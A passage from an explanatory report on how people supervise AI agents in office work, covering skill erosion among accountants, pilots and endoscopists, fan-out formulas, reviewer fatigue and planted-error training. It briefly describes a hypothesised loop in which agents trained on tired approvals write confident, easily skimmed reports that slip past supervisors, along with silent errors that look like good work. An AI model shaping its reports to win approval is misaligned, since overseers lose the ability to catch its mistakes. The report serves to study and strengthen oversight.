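The evidence comes from interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost the skill themselves, and it relies on their memories instead of tests. Some of the trouble may also have come from a badly planned change of software. A firm that replaces a program without listing everything the program did can miss a step even if its staff are skilled. But skilled staff would probably have noticed the missing step before the tax agency did.

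AccComp's program followed fixed rules and rarely failed, so the study does not show what happens when the software makes mistakes. A clerk whose agent gets a few drafts in a hundred wrong has more reminders to stay alert, but only if the clerk finds out about the errors. If AccComp's program had started to leave out a step, accountants who passed on its reports unread would have had no way of knowing.

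### Pilots flying without their computers

Pilots are a useful test because they practise some of their automated tasks more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about five hours each. They had nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience on average. A second pilot sat beside them and carried out routine requests but did not offer advice or point out problems.

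The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well. When they flew towards the airport on autopilot, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions. Without the autopilot or the display that shows how to steer, they did so on 7 of 48. Altitude errors rose from 1 of 48 to 5 of 48. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest decline. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew without either aid to keep in practice.

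The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which normally follows a programmed route. They had to use radio beacons on the ground and keep track of the route themselves. All 16 had trained on this method, but none had practised it recently.

| Task without the flight computer | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
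| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude when landing | 3 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots remembered how to work the beacon equipment, but their serious errors came from failing to consult the chart, keep track of their position, or work out what had to happen next.

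Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. The pilots noticed that something was wrong much more often than they worked out what it was. When one altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five who did not, and seven of the 11 who did, strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When a heading indicator failed, 15 pilots commented on it, ten checked another instrument and nine identified the fault.

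The researchers asked pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when flying on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying fully by hand. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, but lose them if they think about other things. This is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because some pilots may concentrate less well whatever they are doing.

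The study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. It shows which tasks they found hard, but their decline is an inference from the training they said they had received. The navigation tasks may also have been harder than the hand-flying ones from the start. A 1971 experiment, summarised by Casner and colleagues, did measure change. Researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them from flying and tested them again after four months. The pilots' physical control of the aircraft had lasted well, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of steps and recognise abnormal situations had declined significantly.

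Office work relies almost entirely on the kind of skill that faded. Matching an invoice involves no physical skill like steering, which people seem to retain. The clerk has to recall what should happen, keep track of what has happened and recognise when the two differ.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

The medical evidence has attracted more attention, but it is harder to interpret. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking possible growths on the screen.

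*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared examinations from about three months before and after the system was introduced.

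| Period | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

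The bottom row suggests that something else may also have changed. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. If nothing else had changed, the doctors should have found adenomas in more than 28.4% of examinations with AI, but they found them in only 25.3%. Either the doctors had become worse at searching both with and without AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

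The fall in the adenoma detection rate may be due to a change in the patients. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the later group without AI were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the researchers could not fully adjust for it. However, the later group also included more men, which should have raised the rate because men have more adenomas.

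A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI could have settled much of this, but the study had none. The rate fell most at the centres that had started highest, which would also happen if their early results had been unusually good by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

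Even if AI was responsible, three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI. The doctors seem more likely to have changed their habits than to have forgotten how to find growths. Doctors used to a system that marks growths for them may search less actively when it is off. The researchers similarly suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without it. If so, reminding people to search for themselves might work better than retraining them.

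*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, however, describes that study's result as a "reassuring signal". The Polish result therefore does not establish that AI makes doctors worse, but it is a reason to run better trials, and Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised ones.

### Skills that never form

The accountants, pilots and doctors had nearly all learned their work before a machine took it over, but someone who starts as a supervisor may never learn it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that the available data provide little evidence on this. Records of AI use show what people ask for and produce, but not whether they could do the task alone. Controlled experiments can test that directly, but only in narrow settings, and their results depend heavily on how people use the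 AI. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population.

Two accountants at AccComp, Amy and Mary (pseudonyms), joined the unit at about the time the fixed-asset program arrived. They had plenty of experience with standard cases, but the program handled the difficult ones, so they never learned those as well as their older colleague had. When the firm withdrew the program, the older accountant had to recover knowledge, while Amy and Mary had to learn some of it for the first time. The researchers call both problems "skill erosion".

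An employer should distinguish workers who have lost a skill from those who never learned it, because they need different training. Someone who used to match invoices may need only a few practice cases to remember how, while someone who has never done it needs to learn the work from the beginning, with feedback. A skill that was never learned is also harder to notice than one that was lost, because a new clerk has no earlier performance to compare with. The new clerk's approvals may look the same as an experienced colleague's, since most of the agent's drafts are right.

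Casner and colleagues caution that their encouraging result for hand-flying assumes pilots master the skill early on, and that it may no longer hold if airlines cut back that training. An office would be making a similar cut if it stopped teaching new staff to match invoices because the agent does it.

It is probably safest for new clerks to do the work by hand, including unusual cases such as part-deliveries and credit notes, before they supervise an agent. None of these studies shows how many weeks this should take. The training would also take up some of the time that the agent was meant to save, so a firm under pressure may be tempted to skip it, and the harm may not appear until the experienced clerks leave.

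### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026). They claim that long use of agents weakens the attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work that supervisors need.

They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers may treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, but a tired supervisor tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers train the agent on those approvals, it will write more confident reports that are easier to skim, which makes careless approval more likely. They present this as a possibility and do not show that it has occurred.

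Their position paper reports no new experiment. Its evidence comes from aviation, medicine, programming and other uses of AI. Much of this evidence shows people supervising machines badly, for example by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, but does not show that supervising makes people worse at it. A clerk who catches 40% of errors in both the first month and the twelfth is a poor checker but has not lost any ability.

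The more direct evidence in the paper is about other activities. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but did not measure how well anyone catches an agent's mistakes. Several developers have reported that reviewing an agent's code is dull and leaves them out of touch with the code, which may reflect boredom more than lost skill. The Polish study and most of the pilot study measured how well people worked without the machine, and only the instrument failures in the pilot study tested whether people could spot and diagnose a machine's faults.

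A direct test would follow two groups of clerks for a year, one supervising agents and the other matching invoices by hand, and give both the same set of faulty drafts at the start and the end. Without such a test, the claim by Mitchell and colleagues is a reasonable prediction based on neighbouring fields.

They expect the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a fair point about live supervision, but it applies less well to a clerk who reviews finished drafts, which are more like search results.

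### Which skills can lapse

Losing a skill is often harmless. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite handwriting, which typing has largely replaced, and changing gears by hand. They note that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. AccComp's program served the firm well for seven years, with fewer errors and less tedious work, and the trouble started when the firm took it away. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that their finding "does not mean AI should be avoided".

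A supervisor can safely lose a skill if they could still tell a right result from a wrong one without it. A clerk can forget how to type in invoices quickly, lay out a tax form or add up a long column, because software does these things reliably and the results are easy to check another way. But the clerk still needs to know what each document proves, which steps a payment has to go through and how to trace a figure back to its source. AccComp's accountants did not need to calculate depreciation by hand as fast as the program did, but they needed to know that someone had to record the difference between the tax and accounting figures.

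The skills worth keeping seem to be the ones that fade. The pilots could still steer and tune a radio, but many lost track of where they were in the procedure. The amount of work involved also matters. A firm may be able to wait if the agent breaks down for a day, but during a month-long breakdown someone has to do the matching by hand, so at least a few people need to know how.

### Practising by hand

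Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Operators may welcome this. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. Aviation rules already limit how long pilots can go without practice. According to Casner and colleagues, the limit is almost two years for flying alone by sight and six months for flying by instruments, which demands more thought.

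An office clerk could match ten invoices a week without the agent. At ten minutes each, this would take 100 minutes, or a little over 4% of a 37.5-hour week. The clerk would stay familiar with the documents and the order of the steps, and could compare the results with the agent's.

Matching ordinary invoices would not prepare the clerk for unusual ones, though. A problem that affects one invoice in 500 would appear about twice a week among the agent's 1,000 weekly drafts, but only about once a year among the ten invoices that the clerk matches by hand each week. In the pilot study, pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures. The clerk's ten invoices should therefore include difficult cases that someone has picked out, as AccComp's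 workshops did.

No study here compares supervisors who practise by hand with supervisors who do not. The case for practice rests on Bainbridge's reasoning, the older finding that mental skills fade within months, and AccComp's recovery once its accountants had to do the work again. That is enough to justify 100 minutes of practice a week for payments, where a missed step can be expensive, but the same time would be hard to justify for newsletters.

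## How many agents one person can supervise

Clerks who practice doing the work by hand have less time to supervise agents, but a firm saves more with each extra agent one clerk can oversee. Engineers faced the same problem when they wanted one operator to run several robots or drones, and developed a way to estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working without neglecting any.

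### A formula from robotics

The estimate starts from how long a person can safely ignore a machine. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use the example of a simple robot that moves in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it keeps making acceptable progress without attention. The interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it going again. A robot with a neglect time of N and an interaction time of I takes up I/(N + I) of the user's time, and fan-out is 1 divided by that share:

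fan-out = (N + I)/I = N/I + 1.

A car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1, and nobody can drive two at once.

Suppose an invoice agent works on a batch unaided for 20 minutes, and a clerk then needs 4 minutes to review its drafts. Each agent takes 4 minutes in every 24, or a sixth of the clerk's time, so the clerk can supervise six (20/4 + 1). At any moment, five agents are running and the clerk is reviewing the work of the sixth.

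This works only if the agents finish in perfect rotation and the clerk moves between them instantly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time, W, for machines that need attention and are not getting it:

fan-out = N/(I + W) + 1.

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If queueing and regaining context add 4 minutes to each batch, the clerk's fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5. (Cummings and Mitchell count regaining context as part of the interaction, but interaction and waiting times are added together, so the result is the same.) A careful 10-minute review gives a fan-out of 3 with no waiting and 2.4 with 4 minutes of waiting.

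Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. It treats every minute of waiting as a loss, which makes sense for a drone flying into danger, but a finished draft payment can often wait without harm. If 2 of the 4 extra minutes are harmless queueing and the clerk spends the other 2 regaining context, the formula should count only 6 minutes per batch, which gives a fan-out of 4.3.

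### Why agents queue

Queues form even when the clerk has time to spare. Suppose an agent runs for 20 minutes on average and the clerk takes 4 minutes on average to review its work, with both times varying at random. The clerk reviews the agents in the order they finish. A standard queueing calculation, which assumes both times are exponentially distributed, gives these results.

| Agents | Share of time the clerk is reviewing | Average wait for the clerk | Batches reviewed per hour |
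|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 9.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 10.7 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 12.1 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 13.9 |

With six agents, the clerk has nothing to review for about a fifth of the day, yet each batch waits almost 6 minutes, because the agents finish at irregular times, sometimes several at once. Going from four agents to eight raises output by only about 55%. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar plateau for robots, where adding another robot doesn't help once the user is overloaded.

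People also start to perform worse before they run out of time. Cummings and Mitchell cite three studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, this clerk could supervise four agents, but five would be slightly too many. The limit comes from research on controlling machines, so it is only a rough guide for an office. The 70% would also have to include the clerk's other work, such as answering the phone.

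### Operators with several robots or drones

In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review, one operator could control between one and 12 aircraft, or between one and eight ground vehicles. These ranges are too wide to give an employer a single number, but a 2004 experiment helps explain them.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people search mazes with simulated robots. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and measured how many were active on average. The first participants were paid university students with about 30 minutes' training on each type of robot, but some made little effort. The researchers then held races with cash prizes for groups of eight people. The figures below come from those races.

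| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

People could run three to five times as many robots when the robots planned a route as when they stopped at every obstacle. They could also run more robots in easier mazes, and fewer when they had to scroll the display to see the whole maze. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can run, therefore depends on the machine, the task and the display as well as on the person. For example, a clerk who can manage five agents on routine invoices may manage only two on contracts.

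When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9 because each robot reached its next obstacle sooner. People could no longer keep even one robot busy all the time. A faster office agent also returns work sooner, but the clerk needs just as long to check it unless the agent makes fewer mistakes or presents its work more clearly.

Trust also affected neglect times. People often redirected a robot before it got stuck, or gave it short trips because they doubted it could handle a long one, so they left robots alone for less time than the robots' abilities allowed. In the simulation this caution probably reduced output somewhat, but a clerk who checks on an agent early may catch an error before the agent builds on it.

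Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment on waiting. Twelve students and military personnel each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Nine had piloting experience, averaging 120 hours, but none had operated drones in service. All had 90 to 120 minutes of training and had to pass a practice mission, which is more preparation than many offices give staff before they supervise an agent. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

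Drones waited mainly because operators had not noticed that they needed help. This kind of waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in a queue while the operator dealt with another drone. It made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, where total waiting includes the time operators took to solve a problem. Someone supervising several office agents could likewise fail to notice that one has stalled in a window they have not opened.

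Four groups of three people each used a different kind of software support. With the most automated kind, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan's scale. Even with this support, including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36%, and the largest reduction among the four groups was 67%.

The group that struggled most had a display meant to help them by highlighting periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggesting deadlines to move. They became so absorbed in clearing these future conflicts that they lost track of current problems. Each group had only three people, so this could be chance, but it is a reason to test a dashboard before using it to organise a clerk's day. Everyone in the experiment supervised four drones, so the fan-out figures are calculated from waiting times and do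 not show how people would have coped with two drones or eight.

### A quick review gives the highest fan-out

Neither formula accounts for whether the supervisor's attention helps. Olsen and Goodrich recognise a version of this problem in robots. A robot that is quickly approaching its target may seem effective but be making negative progress because it is heading into a dead end. An agent that makes a silent error also appears to be working well, and the formula counts it as safely neglected.

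The omission favours careless supervisors. A clerk who approves each batch after a 10-second glance has an interaction time of a sixth of a minute and a fan-out of 121. The next table compares this clerk with two who take longer, assuming that one batch in ten contains an error and that the agents finish in perfect rotation. The detection rates are invented.

| Review of each batch | Agents | Batches per hour | Uncaught errors per hour |
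|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, catching no errors | 121 | 360 | 36 |
| 4 minutes, catching 40% | 6 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 10 minutes, catching 80% | 3 | 6 | 0.12 |

Cutting the review from 10 minutes to 4 doubles the fan-out but multiplies uncaught errors by more than seven. Each hour, the clerk finishes nine more batches and misses 0.78 more errors, so the shorter review is worthwhile only if an uncaught error does less harm than the benefit of about 11 or 12 finished batches. That may be true of newsletters but is unlikely to be true of payments.

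Longer reviews are not always better, as the scheduling task in the coding-agent study showed. People in the gauge experiments missed more when they had other jobs to do, so supervisors may also miss more as they take on more agents, even if they spend as long on each review as before.

The clerk in the earlier examples may be unable to check everything that even one agent does, since that agent takes 200 actions a day. If each action needed a three-minute comparison with a delivery note, checking them all would take ten hours, longer than the 7.5-hour working day. If showing the invoice and the note side by side cut each check to one minute, the job would take three hours and 20 minutes, or 44% of the day. Within the 70% limit, a clerk with no other work could do 105 three-minute checks or 315 one-minute checks a day. A firm that wants each clerk to supervise more agents might do better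 to improve the display, or limit full checks to the riskiest actions, than to ask clerks to work faster.

### Fatigue among people who oversee AI

The formulas also assume that the clerk's hundredth review of the day takes as much effort as the tenth. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how tiring such work is in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, which describes a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. The researchers work for or with BCG, the consultancy behind the "AI employee" experiment.

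Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry", which the survey defined as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, the survey asked whether people had "ever" experienced it. The figure could therefore include people who experienced it only once, and it does not show how many are tired in a normal week. Because the question named AI as the cause, respondents also had to judge whether AI or something else had tired them.

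People whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*. Rogelberg gives reading and interpreting text from a language model as an example of high oversight, and an agent completing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. An invoice agent could therefore fall into either group, depending on whether the clerk reads what it produces.

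The survey has also become known for a limit of three AI tools. People reported higher productivity when they used up to three, and lower productivity when they used four or more. This cannot be read as a limit on how many agents a clerk can supervise, because the number of tools may differ widely from the number of agents. A person may run ten agents in one product, or use a chatbot, a translator, a transcription service and an image generator without running any agents. Axios lists people who oversee several agents among those most at risk, but gives no figure for how many agents are too many.

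These results are all correlations between self-reports. People with heavier workloads may use more tools and also be more tired, and tired people may remember oversight as harder than it was. Nobody measured how many errors the respondents caught. BCG also sells the kind of help the article recommends, such as developing a clear AI strategy and managing workloads better.

But the survey also linked using AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks with less burnout, and workers whose managers gave them training and support reported less brain fry. An agent could therefore make a clerk's day easier by taking over typing, or harder by adding many reports to read. The survey gives firms a good reason to ask their staff which has happened, but it doesn't show how many agents to assign.

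### Managing agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff probably supervise more agents than most people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues), which the company published in October 2026, reports that by August agent hours in interactive sessions outnumbered employee hours six to one. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park 2026), a Korean summary of the report's methods, the count includes subagents, which an agent starts to do parts of its task and which the employee may never deal with directly. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that each person supervised six agents.

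The report describes human attention as the bottleneck, because agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, objects that such a measure can include the hours after someone has gone home for the night. Anthropic leaves out waits of over 30 minutes when it counts agents' working hours, and doing the same here would remove most of that problem. Even then, the figure would be no reason to hurry a reviewer, because an idle agent costs a firm far less than an idle employee. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

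Employees increasingly use Claude for what the report calls meta-work, which includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing for other agents, and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, and Hochstein puts the highest share for any group at 29%, in infrastructure. These are shares of sessions, not working time, so they do not show how much of the week staff spend managing agents. The figures may also contain errors, because an automatic classifier identified meta-work from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

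Estimates of reading time are more useful to an office. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long an employee reading 250 words a minute would take to read everything their agents produce in a week. Hochstein lists the results as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

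At that speed, 43 hours of reading is about 645,000 words. Much of this may be intermediate material that nobody needs to read in full, but reading is the quickest part of a review, which can also involve opening a delivery note or phoning a warehouse. An accountant who set aside ten hours a week could read less than a quarter of the output and would have to choose which parts to read.

Agents do little to show which of them needs attention first. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from what one employee told researchers. An engineer compared the agents to children who announce "I need my juice box opened" as urgently as a child with a bleeding finger. Operators in the drone experiment also lost more time because they didn't know which machine needed them than because they were busy.

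Some employees have responded by building an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. This could shorten the queue, but the sorting agent might rank a silent error last, since nothing about it looks urgent. An office could instead rank requests by what each requested action can damage.

Anthropic's figures come from one company that makes the agents, employs many engineers and encourages heavy use. The raw data are not public. The output measures listed in Park's summary of the report include the number of invoices each accounts payable employee processes. The quality measures it lists, such as how often someone later deletes or reverts the work, apply only to code. If a payables team processed twice as many invoices but missed more duplicates, the invoice count would rise and none of the listed measures would capture the errors.

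### Setting a number for an office

None of these researchers gave office workers different numbers of agents and compared how many errors they caught. The Microsoft participants who checked aquarium prices ran three tasks at once, but nobody ran one or six for comparison. A firm will therefore have to find its own limit by trial.

A firm can estimate how many agents one person can supervise from the time needed for review. It can decide which actions need a full check, time how long a competent clerk takes to do one properly, and calculate how many checks fit into about 70% of the hours available. Dividing that by the number of checks each agent requires gives the number of agents. For some work the result will be less than one, and the firm will have to slow the agent down, narrow its task or accept that part of its output goes unchecked.

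A clerk could start with one agent and take on a second only if the detection rate stays high enough. Output and the clerk's own sense of control are poor substitutes for this measure, since both can stay high while errors get through. Rechecking all 4,000 actions that one agent takes in four weeks would take 200 hours at three minutes each. Planting a few dozen known errors in the clerk's normal work would give a rough estimate in much less time.

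## What training adds: phishing drills, X-ray screening and practice with faulty automation

Planted errors can train people as well as test them, and many organisations already use them for both. Employers send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. In both cases, people have to notice something rare that looks like routine work.

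### Fake phishing emails at a hospital system

Phishing training usually sends anyone who clicks the link in a fake email to a page that explains what they missed. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, including doctors, nurses and office staff. The employees got one fake email a month for eight months in 2023.

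The hospital system randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. Each came in a general version and a version about the email the person had just clicked on. The click rates below are simple averages over the ten emails in the study.

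| What people saw after clicking | Average click rate | Median time on the page | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message (control group) | 13.8% | – | – |
| Static page, general | 12.2% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Static page about the email | 12.0% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Interactive exercise, general | 11.9% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Interactive exercise about the email | 12.1% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

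Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or about one fewer click for every 58 emails. The effect on people who saw the training was probably larger, because the average includes the roughly four in ten people in the training groups who never clicked and so were never shown it. The choice of email affected the click rate far more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31% on one about holiday policy. Training reduced clicks on the holiday message by only about 0.3 percentage points.

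More than a third of people closed the training page immediately, whatever the format, and over half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. People completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated training does not explain why so many left early.

People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who got one but had not finished any. Finishing a static page made no significant difference, and people who finished several static pages did worse. Ho and colleagues see this contrast as some evidence that the interactive exercises taught people something, because conscientious people would presumably finish static pages too. But finishing an exercise meant answering every question, so the people who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

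The hospital staff also had to take an annual online security course. How recently they had taken it had no detectable relationship with whether they clicked.

An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training after a click could even make people more likely to fall for later emails. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped slightly, but according to Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well. The benefit may therefore come more from the reminder than from what the training teaches. The follow-up also found that training could make employees overconfident.

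### How far this applies to an agent's errors

Phishing emails and an agent's silent errors both look plausible and appear while people are working on something else. The hardest to spot match what the person already expects, such as an email about holidays or a draft payment to a familiar supplier.

But the clerk has some advantages over the hospital staff. Checking drafts is part of the clerk's job, whereas a nurse opens an email to find out what it says. The clerk also sees the same kind of document hundreds of times a week and can compare it with a delivery note. And most of an agent's errors are accidents, whereas phishing emails are designed to deceive.

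The hospital result therefore applies most directly to an annual online course about AI, or to a page of tips that appears after a clerk misses an error. It is weaker evidence against an hour of supervised practice during work hours, because hardly anyone in the trial did anything similar. In the laboratory studies that made phishing training look effective, volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on it. But the benefit may not last. Ho and colleagues cite research in which scores on security quizzes returned to their earlier level within four or five months, and another study in which the gain disappeared after one month.

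Lain and colleagues had more success when they asked staff to report suspicious emails. The reports revealed new attacks quickly without overloading the company, and people kept reporting over long periods. An office could do the same with agents. If several clerks supervise copies of the same agent, one who notices it misreading credit notes can warn the others, so the firm does not need every clerk to catch every kind of error.

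### False weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners get more frequent practice. Threat image projection, which many countries require, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the item, the system immediately identifies it as fictional. Real threats are too rare for screeners to learn from them how well they are doing, but the projected images give them frequent targets and feedback.

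The system also measures screeners' performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, at many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect too few of the false threats to take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work. At one European airport, screeners detected 88% of the false threats.

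That figure may overstate their skill, because some of the images look unrealistic. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 images from this airport and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. A screener who learns to spot bad editing may do well on the test without getting better at finding weapons. An office could make the same mistake by planting an invoice from a supplier nobody has heard of.

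There is some evidence that the practice helps with real searches. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that one study found threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, and that screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the paper also notes that the system's performance data are classified, so it is hard to tell how well airports have set it up.

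### Short bursts of frequent targets

Laboratory experiments can show the effect of planted targets more precisely. People tend to miss rare things, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried to counter this by interrupting a long search with short periods in which targets were common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the procedure. Participants searched 1,000 simulated luggage images, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. Ten bursts of 40 images were interspersed among these. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and participants learned whether they had been right.

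With the bursts, people did not miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. They also raised more false alarms and could tell the two kinds of bag apart only about as well as before, which means they had lowered their threshold for objecting. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried that increased detection of rare targets. The others included having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly.

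Later studies used the same method with professional baggage screeners and with cytologists, who look for signs of cancer in cell samples. In both groups, the bursts also made people better at distinguishing targets from harmless items. Planted targets can therefore improve people's ability to search, though sometimes they only make people more willing to flag items.

Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets evenly through the work instead. Students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and gave students feedback on them. Detection rose, false alarms stayed at around 1%, and students spent about 8% longer on displays without a T.

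In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, but for some of them every planted target was the same letter. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers planted most often, which may explain the result. These findings suggest that an office that plants only wrong quantities would not make its clerks better at noticing changed bank details.

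How long the effect lasts is less clear. Chen and Howe write that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a longer effect in data from 803 people, many of them medical students, who judged pictures of skin marks in sets of 80. After a set with feedback in which half the marks were cancerous, people were more willing to call marks cancerous throughout the next set, even if they did that set on another day. Sets without feedback had little or no effect on the next one.

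Feedback could also do harm. People who received feedback on a set of marks of which only 20% were cancerous became more reluctant to report cancer afterwards. A clerk who is told whether each draft in an ordinary batch was right, when nearly all are, might also come to object less. Feedback on a sample that includes enough errors would be safer.

### Planting errors in an office

Copying Wolfe's bursts directly would take a lot of time. At his ratio of 400 practice images to 1,000 real ones, a clerk with 200 drafts a day would have to check 80 practice drafts as well. Even if the draft and the delivery note appear side by side and each check takes a minute, this would add an hour and 20 minutes to the day.

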